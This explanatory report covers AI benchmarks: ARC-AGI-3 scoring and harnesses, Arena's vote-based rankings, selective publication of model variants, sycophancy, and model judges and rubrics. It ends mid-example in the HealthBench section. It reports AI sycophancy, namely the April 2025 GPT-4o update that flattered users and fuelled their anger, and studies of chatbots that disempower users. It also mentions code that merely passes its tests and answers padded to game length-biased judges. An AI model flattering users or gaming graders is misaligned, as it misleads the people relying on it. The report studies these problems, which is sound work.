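ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. At launch, the prompt for models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", with no explanation of what winning involved. The player has to work out both the goal and the controls by experiment.

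One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player might press a key, see a coloured square move, and guess that the square is their piece. A few moves later, they might hit another shape and learn that it is dangerous. The first level of every game is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The foundation set up a small studio to design the games. To keep them unfamiliar, the designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures, conventions such as green for "go", and resemblances to existing video games. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. After the tutorial level, random play was supposed to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

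Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models over the internet, and the last 55 are fully private and reserved for the competition. The private games are harder, and most of their mechanics don't appear in the public ones.

### The human players

The foundation paid members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, with a $5 bonus for every game they finished. 486 people tried 414 candidate games. About ten people played each game, and nobody played the same game twice. A game qualified only if at least two people finished every level.

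ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and players finished the game in 145 (42%) of them. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. A model that scores 100% has therefore done much better than most of the people who took the test.

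### Scoring by squared efficiency

A model's score on a level compares the number of actions it took with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)<sup>2</sup>.

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, its efficiency is 10/100, or 0.1, and its score is 0.1<sup>2</sup>, or 1%. A model that takes 20 actions gets 25%. Without the squaring it would get 50%, which the foundation considered too generous for a solver that needed twice as many actions as a person. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer before each one doesn't lower a model's score.

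Under the rules the foundation published at launch, the model in the first example would have scored zero. To save money, official tests stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions, so the attempt would have ended after 50 actions.

Later levels count for more. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* weights each level by its number, so in a game with five levels the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

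(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 7/15 ≈ 47%.

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 67%. The total score is the average across games.

ARC Prize made two changes to these rules in April 2026. The baseline had been the second-best player on each level, but in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the minimum number of moves out of reach. The baseline is now the median player among those who completed the level. If five people completed a level in 6, 8, 10, 14 and 20 actions, the baseline rises from 8 to 10, and a model that takes 20 actions gets 25% instead of 16%. Because the median excludes people who gave up, the baseline for a hard level comes from a few of the better players.

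The other change raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old cap, a player who took far fewer actions than the baseline on four levels of a five-level game, but twice as many on level 2, would score 90% for the game. The extra credit on the other levels now raises that score to 100%, which is still the maximum for a whole game. (The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper would allow 132% for a level, but the paper's text and the current documentation both give 115%.) ARC Prize found that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

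### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now reports scores with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it decides what the model sees, remembers and can do. These are some of the main results on the semi-private games:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
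| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The December figures come from Faisal's report of the annual results ARC Prize announced on 4 December, except for Fable's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's table of results. That table doesn't list the harness, but its figures for the other two December models match their Provider Adapter scores.

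Many smaller or cheaper models still score very low on the ARC-AGI-3 games, including some that do well on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Stronger models had a similar gap a few months earlier. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

### What a model keeps between moves

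The two harnesses differ in how they handle a reasoning model's private chain of thought and what they do when a game's record gets too long for the model to read.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Discarded after each move | Kept |
| Screens, moves and visible replies | Kept until the record is too long | Kept until the record is too long |
| When the record is too long | The oldest parts disappear | A summary replaces the older parts |

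OpenAI argued for the second arrangement in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). Its engineers had noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol spent a long time on each move and made little progress. Under the official harness, the model couldn't see the reasoning behind its earlier moves, so it had to interpret the game afresh every turn. It also lost the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 screens fit within that limit, and a single late level can take a person 50 actions. With its reasoning kept and older material summarised, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games instead of 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that this is the fairer test because it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its products.

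ARC Prize defends the Standard harness in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, which makes comparisons fair. It also supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and a model can preserve any information by writing it in its visible reply. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. It treats the Provider Adapter as a separate test of how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it.

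The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as saying that general-purpose settings are acceptable if developers didn't create them for the benchmark and every customer can use them. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but accepted this as long as they report the settings and the cost.

For most purposes OpenAI has the better argument. Human testers could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions that produced the human baseline, as well as to the products people use. The Standard harness also tests whether a model writes useful notes to itself. That is a real ability, but a low score could mean either that the model didn't understand the game or that it didn't write down what it had understood.

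GPT-6 Astra's scores at different settings point the same way. OpenAI lets users choose how much private reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, the model did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This is probably because a model without private reasoning has to think in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, the private reasoning setting made hardly any difference.

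In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tested the effect of memory more directly. In a made-up task, a small OpenAI model had to recall an earlier fact and choose it from ten options. With the full record, it was right 200 times out of 200. When the harness had dropped the relevant part, the model was still right all 200 times if it could look the fact up again, but only 15 times if it couldn't, which is about what guessing would give. In a game, a model that forgets a rule may be able to rediscover it, but only by using extra actions, which the squared scoring penalizes heavily.

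Lencevicius then tested what caused the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The gap was 63 percentage points. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of it when the prompt also included an invitation to take notes. Without that invitation, the summaries closed 43%, and keeping the private reasoning closed the rest. Notes and retained reasoning therefore seem to have much the same effect. The exact percentages are uncertain because each game was run only once in each configuration.

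### Harnesses built for the games

Some researchers have gone further and built harnesses specifically for these games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 85.1% with a harness that lets the model run code, keep a memory and check its predictions about each move. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got the same model to 95.35%. Their system has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. When a game went badly, they replayed it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, which raises the total.

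ARC Prize keeps such results off its official leaderboard because a hand-built harness can contain its designers' insights. It had seen this in early tests, where researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. This objection is weaker for NVIDIA's harness, which has only 50 lines of instructions for playing the games, though its designers knew what kind of games to expect.

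The competition tests these methods on games that neither the designers nor the models have seen. Entries must run offline, so the fully private games never reach any company's servers. The team Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in design, training and how the model runs, rather than to any single component.

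### Reasoning, practice or memory

Poor memory handling, rather than faulty reasoning, may explain some of the early failures. In spring 2026 ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored under 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize attributed the low scores to three recurring reasoning mistakes. But OpenAI later saw similar floundering in GPT-5.6 Sol, and much of it went away when the model could see its earlier thoughts.

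But memory can't explain most of the improvement from one model to the next. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in under two months. When both models kept their reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private games, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public ones. The Standard prompt has changed since March and now invites the model to carry notes forward, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 55 points.

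Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. Each game is a program that registers a win automatically, so a developer could generate thousands like it and train a model on them, as the foundation believes happened with the earlier puzzles. Official tests also send the semi-private games to the companies' servers, and the foundation accepts the small risk of a leak. The offline competition shows that a system can score above 70% without any leak, but the entrants designed their systems for this benchmark, so their success could have come from practice on the format.

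Astra also played efficiently, which counts against the idea that it won by brute force. At its maximum setting, with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that models able to finish the games would still need more exploration than people. Astra kept notes on object positions and the rules it had found, in a shorthand it invented as it played.

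But the number of actions covers only part of what Chollet's definition includes. It reflects experience within the game but not what the model learned in training, so a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would look like a fast learner. It also excludes the cost of running the model. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted.

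Most likely, models did get much better at working out unfamiliar games, and the first scores made them look worse than they were. How far the improvement extends beyond small, turn-based games on a grid is a separate question. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim the model is a general intelligence, partly because every game has fixed rules and a definite goal.

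The choice of harness also affects which model scores highest. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness but scores slightly lower with the Provider Adapter. Scores with the adapter are now too close to the maximum to separate the leading models.

### Novelty from a release date

An easier way to find unfamiliar problems is to use something released after the model's training data ends. OpenAI gives the example of Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge cutoff. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, showed the model beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges. The model used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next.

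This kind of test needs no secret problems, and the game is much richer than anything in ARC-AGI-3. But the game is a weaker test of novelty, because a sequel shares many ideas with the original, which players have discussed online for years, and the cards' effects are written on them. A single win also gives no success rate, and there is no human baseline for comparison. The win does help put the 7.8% in context, because a model that could win a new and fairly complicated card game was probably not as poor at learning games as its official ARC-AGI-3 score suggested.

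New games stay unfamiliar only until developers train on them, so anyone who relies on release dates has to keep finding newer ones. The same is true of each year's AIME questions. ARC Prize's private games should stay unfamiliar longer, but outsiders can't inspect them for mistakes or check how different they are from the public ones.

### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes the subject of ARC-AGI-4 as open-ended innovation.

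A test of open-ended tasks will probably need a different kind of scoring from ARC-AGI-3, which can count actions because every level has a definite end that software can detect. With an open-ended task, someone has to decide whether an idea is new and whether it is any good.

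## What do people's votes between answers show about helpfulness?

Most requests for help are open-ended too. Someone who wants a letter to their landlord has no answer key, but they can usually say which of two letters they prefer. Researchers call this choice a pairwise preference, and the website Arena collects such choices as votes. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. According to Arena (2026), more than 10 million people now use it each month, and users have cast over 82 million votes.

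### From a prompt to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types any request, and two models answer it side by side. The site hides the models' names until the visitor votes for one of the answers or declares a tie. Visitors can also chat with models they choose by name, but Arena leaves votes from those chats out of its rankings because the models aren't anonymous. A new model joins the rankings after receiving at least 1,000 votes, and usually more.

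Ranking models by how often they win would be unfair to any model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a well-established statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each language model a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(R<sub>A</sub> − R<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>).

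If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Since 10<sup>−0.25</sup> is about 0.56, A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%.

| Rating lead | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 15 | 52% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. A computer finds the ratings that make the votes most likely. The method can compare two models even if voters never saw them paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. The prediction fails if voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of ratings can reproduce that pattern.

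The leading models now have very similar scores. In the ranking for 16–22 November 2026, published by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1488. By the formula, Gemini would win about 53% of votes against Claude and 56% against Kimi, so people would prefer the 22nd model's answer almost as often as the first's.

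Models with similar Arena ratings can have different strengths. Maimon and colleagues compared two models rated 1322 and 1316 and found that their strengths differed substantially across the eight factors in their analysis. A user who mostly needs one kind of help could find one model much better than the other.

### Why votes looked like the answer

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticises Arena at length but also explains why it became so influential. Academic multiple-choice tests had stopped reflecting the open-ended ways people use models. Arena's prompts come from people who want something, and nobody has to write a correct answer in advance. About 70% of each month's prompts are new, so memorising old ones is of limited use.

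Voters also know things that the writer of a benchmark can't. The person who asked for the letter knows whether the landlord is a friend, whether this is the first complaint or the fifth, and how angry they want to sound. They can take this into account without explaining it. That makes a vote a more direct measure of helpfulness than a score on a math benchmark, at least for the qualities a reader can judge immediately.

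### Length, formatting and tone

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Arena researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high while Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. They suspected that voters were rewarding long and heavily formatted answers, so they added four features to the Bradley–Terry calculation: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. They call this adjustment style control.

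For length alone, the adjusted formula is

P(A beats B) = σ(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γz),

where each β is a model's strength (its rating divided by about 174), σ is the S-shaped function from earlier, and γ is the effect of length on votes. The difference in length, z, is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. An extra 20 words hardly matter in a 500-word answer, but they double the length of a 20-word one.

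Suppose A and B are equally strong, A writes 600 words where B writes 200, and γ is 0.6 (a made-up value). Then z = 400/800 = 0.5, and A wins σ(0.3) = 57% of the votes. Without style control, the calculation would attribute A's lead to quality and rate it 52 points above B. Style control attributes the lead to length and rates the two models equally. The calculation can estimate γ from the votes because each model's answers vary in length, so it can compare how often the same model wins with longer and shorter answers.

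Style control changed the ranking. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length mattered far more than any formatting feature.

The adjustment can't fully separate style from substance, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Writing out the steps of a solution makes an answer longer and may also make it better, so penalising length could remove some of the credit a model deserves. Formatting can also make an answer more helpful, since a recipe is easier to follow as a numbered list than as one long paragraph. Only an experiment that varied length while keeping the content the same could show how much of the effect is bias, and the researchers said they hoped to run such trials.

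Style control also adjusts only for the features someone thought to include. Arena later looked at emojis and emotional tone, using a Google model to classify each chatbot's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a 100-point lead. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When Arena adjusted for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Better models may also write more cheerful answers, so tone may not explain all of the advantage of very positive answers.

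A preference for longer answers does less damage if people still notice mistakes. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji) tested this by having crowd workers and experts compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got higher ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers can also raise a rating by choosing which results to publish. Singh and colleagues examined about two million Arena votes on 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies had tested many versions of a model anonymously and could publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 private variants in the first three months of 2025. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

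Choosing the best score inflates it even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer submits ten variants with the same true rating, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. Luck will put some measurements too high and others too low. If these errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rating, so publishing it adds

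1.54 × 10 ≈ 15 points.

| Equal variants tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

In early September 2026, 15 points separated first and tenth place on the overall ranking, according to IT之家's September edition. A 15-point boost could therefore move a model from tenth place to the top, although it corresponds to winning only 52% of votes.

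Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but selective publication exploits this noise, and a company that can drop the lower score gains 17 points without changing the model.

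The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena's technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated ratings and that this choice determined the result. Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

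Arena's estimate is plausible. In the September ranking, a new model with 2,906 votes had a margin of error of 11 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 5.6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 13 points by chance. The gain also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model's first 3,000 votes happen to inflate its score by 11 points and it then receives 27,000 more, those first votes make up only a tenth of the total, and the inflation falls to about 1 point.

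*Feedback on Figure 7* also argues that variants often differ in quality, and that helping a developer find the best one is part of what a benchmark is for. This is reasonable if the voters' favourite is also the most helpful. But if voters like cheerful and lengthy answers, testing 27 variants helps the developer find the one with the longest, most cheerful answers. Fresh votes would correct for luck, but they would still confirm that variant's high rating because they come from people with the same tastes.

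Training on Arena's data could have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that the result doesn't apply to its own rankings, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The objection is fair, but ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's, so training on Arena data probably helps somewhat in Arena's rankings too.

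Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants privately. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release, and it publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules that would make every private score public and limit each company to testing a few variants at once. Arena also has more at stake commercially than it did as a university project. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

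### Who votes

Arena's voters choose to take part, and nobody knows how well they represent the people who use chatbots. For the HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited a more balanced group. The researchers work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such recruitment matters.

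They paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. They recruited from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and adjusted the results to match census data. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models. After at least three exchanges, they picked a winner or declared a tie on five dimensions:

- how well the model did the task and reasoned about it;
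- its style of communication;
- how smoothly it adapted to the conversation;
- trust, ethics and safety;
- the overall winner.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It ranked 13th on HELM, a collection of technical benchmarks, so people's preferences depend on more than what such benchmarks measure. The comparison can't show whether the difference came from helpfulness or charm.

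Voters disagreed more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so some of this movement is probably noise. But the groups were of similar size, so noise alone should have moved the ranks about as much for politics and ethnicity as for age. A website with mostly young voters could therefore give older users poor advice about which model to use.

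The five dimensions also differed in how often people could choose a winner. Only 10% of comparisons for the overall winner were ties, but 65% of those for trust, ethics and safety were. To handle ties, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model with a number ν for each dimension. If two models are equally good, the chance of a tie is

ν / (2 + ν).

A ν of 0.22 gives 10% ties, and a ν of 3.7 gives 65%.

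The models may have tied because they were about equally trustworthy. The researchers suggest another explanation, that ordinary conversations rarely reveal whether a model deserves trust. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and health was the most common subject. Someone who asks two models about a blood pressure drug and gets two confident, polite answers has little reason to trust one more than the other. If one answer is wrong, they probably won't find out before they vote.

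HUMAINE is also limited to two countries and short text conversations. Its participants were paid to talk to a chatbot, so many may have had no real problem to solve. A language model that reviewed the transcripts judged that 93% of the conversations achieved their purpose. Most people were therefore choosing between two answers that were good enough, so small differences in style could decide their vote.

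### Liking an answer and being helped by it

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 suggests that training a model on users' approval can make it more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rewards a model during training for answers that do well on several measures. For this update it added a measure based on whether ChatGPT users had given answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

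Before releasing the new model, OpenAI ran its usual automatic evaluations, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

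OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on its user forum). It later promised to block releases over such problems even when A/B tests look good.

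The votes and thumbs-up ratings recorded what users liked at the time, but OpenAI mistakenly treated them as evidence of what helped. A person who asks whether to quit their job after an argument may well prefer the model that calls the idea brave, though whether the advice was good depends on what happens over the next few months.

Experiments have since found the same preference. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. People voting between the two chatbots would probably have favoured the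 sycophantic one, even though it left them less willing to resolve their conflict.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a related problem in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, namely exchanges that might disempower users by distorting their beliefs, values or actions. For example, someone might let the model decide what to say to a partner and send its message unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users rated conversations with more potential for disempowerment more favourably than others. Their ratings were lower than usual when they seemed to have acted on the model's judgement or words and regretted it. But people who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it kept giving good ratings, perhaps because they still didn't know it was false. Waiting before asking for a rating therefore helps only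 if the user has discovered the problem by then.

Surveys ask about a longer period than a single conversation, but they have similar problems. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) collected 388 responses in late 2025, mostly through technology forums. On a scale from 1 to 5, users rated Claude 3.80 on average, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek 3.78 each. Statistical tests found no significant difference among the three. This is weak evidence that they are equally satisfying, because the comparison included only 45 Claude users and 40 DeepSeek users. Claude's true average could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.1.

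The survey found a much larger difference among users of the same product. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who had started with another chatbot rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues think first impressions set people's expectations, though people who tried another chatbot first may also have different needs. The 1.34-point gap is larger than the 0.85-point gap between the survey's best-rated and worst-rated products. A satisfaction score evidently depends heavily on the user's history as well as on the model.

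### What a voter can see

Votes work best for qualities that are visible in the answer. A voter can tell whether a model addressed the question, whether its explanation was clear, and whether a letter to a landlord sounds right. These qualities are part of helpfulness, and ordinary benchmarks mostly don't measure them. Some are unstated standards that Anthropic wants its models to respect, such as the tone a user expects but hasn't asked for.

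Voters may also be better at judging a product they can try out, because a button that does nothing is easier to notice than a wrong date in a history essay. In early September, the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's ranking for front-end development (building the visible part of websites) was 172 points, which corresponds to the first-place model winning 73% of votes against the tenth. The same gap on the overall ranking was 15 points, though the two rankings included different models, so their spreads aren't strictly comparable.

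Voters have much more trouble spotting errors outside their own knowledge. Petrova and colleagues cite earlier research in which human feedback under-reported factual errors and favoured answers that sounded assertive. In the survey of chatbot users, 170 people described their main frustration; 38 mentioned made-up facts and only five mentioned sycophancy. Flattery may bother people less, but it is also harder to recognise than an invented citation, especially for the person receiving it.

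Even an attentive voter can't see some failures when they vote. If the shop owner from the earlier example can't read code, they would probably vote for delivery-charge code that merely passes the three tests over an honest admission of failure.

More votes make a rating more precise, but they can't add information the voters didn't have. A model judge that imitates those votes will tend to repeat the voters' mistakes. Experts who compare finished work can catch more of the errors, and controlled trials can measure what people achieve with a model's help. Even asking the shop owner a month later whether the charges had been right would be a better measure of helpfulness than the original vote.

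## Can rubrics and model judges grade helpfulness?

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a language model grade answers instead. A model judge can choose the better of two answers to the same request, as a voter on Arena does. It can also check a single answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that often have points attached.

### Judges that compare answers

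*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of model judges. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers of six models. GPT-4 agreed with people's choices 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between people.

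Those figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. When the researchers included both and counted the changed verdicts as ties, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people. Agreement was nearly 100% when one model was far better than the other, but about 70% when they were close in quality, as the leading models now are.

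AlpacaEval, another early benchmark, has 805 requests. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could easily raise this score by prompting a model to give more detail. The baseline model won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

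They corrected for this much as Arena's style control does, with a length term in a regression that here predicts the judge's choices. In simplified form,

P(model wins) = σ(q + φ × tanh(d) + r).

Here q is the model's quality relative to the baseline, r adjusts for the difficulty of the request, and d is the difference in length, in standard deviations. The tanh function keeps the length term between −φ and φ, so the hundredth extra sentence matters less than the first. After fitting the formula to the judge's choices, the researchers set d to zero and recalculate the win rate.

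Suppose, using invented values, that q is −0.3, φ is 1, r is 0 and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the model wins σ(−0.3 + 0.76) = σ(0.46), or 61%, of comparisons. If the answers were equally long, it would win σ(−0.3), or 43%, so its apparent lead came entirely from length.

Length control narrowed the baseline's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. A version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98. But developers can still influence the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one small model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by asking it for shorter or longer answers.

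### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses a rubric for each conversation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The benchmark has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 different criteria. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail.

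Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria used in the study were negative.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring rule. The grader adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, including negative points, and divides the sum by the total positive points available. A result below zero counts as zero.

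For example, suppose a user writes that their father takes a blood thinner, hit his head yesterday and now has a headache. The answer explains that blood thinners make bleeding in the brain more likely and tells the user to take him to an emergency department now, but it also suggests treating the pain with ibuprofen, which can make bleeding worse.

| Criterion (invented) | Points | Met? | Score |
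|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | +10 | Yes | +10 |
| Explains the risk of bleeding in the brain | +6 | Yes | +6 |
| Asks about vomiting, confusion or drowsiness | +4 | No | 0 |
| Suggests ibuprofen or aspirin | −8 | Yes | −8 |

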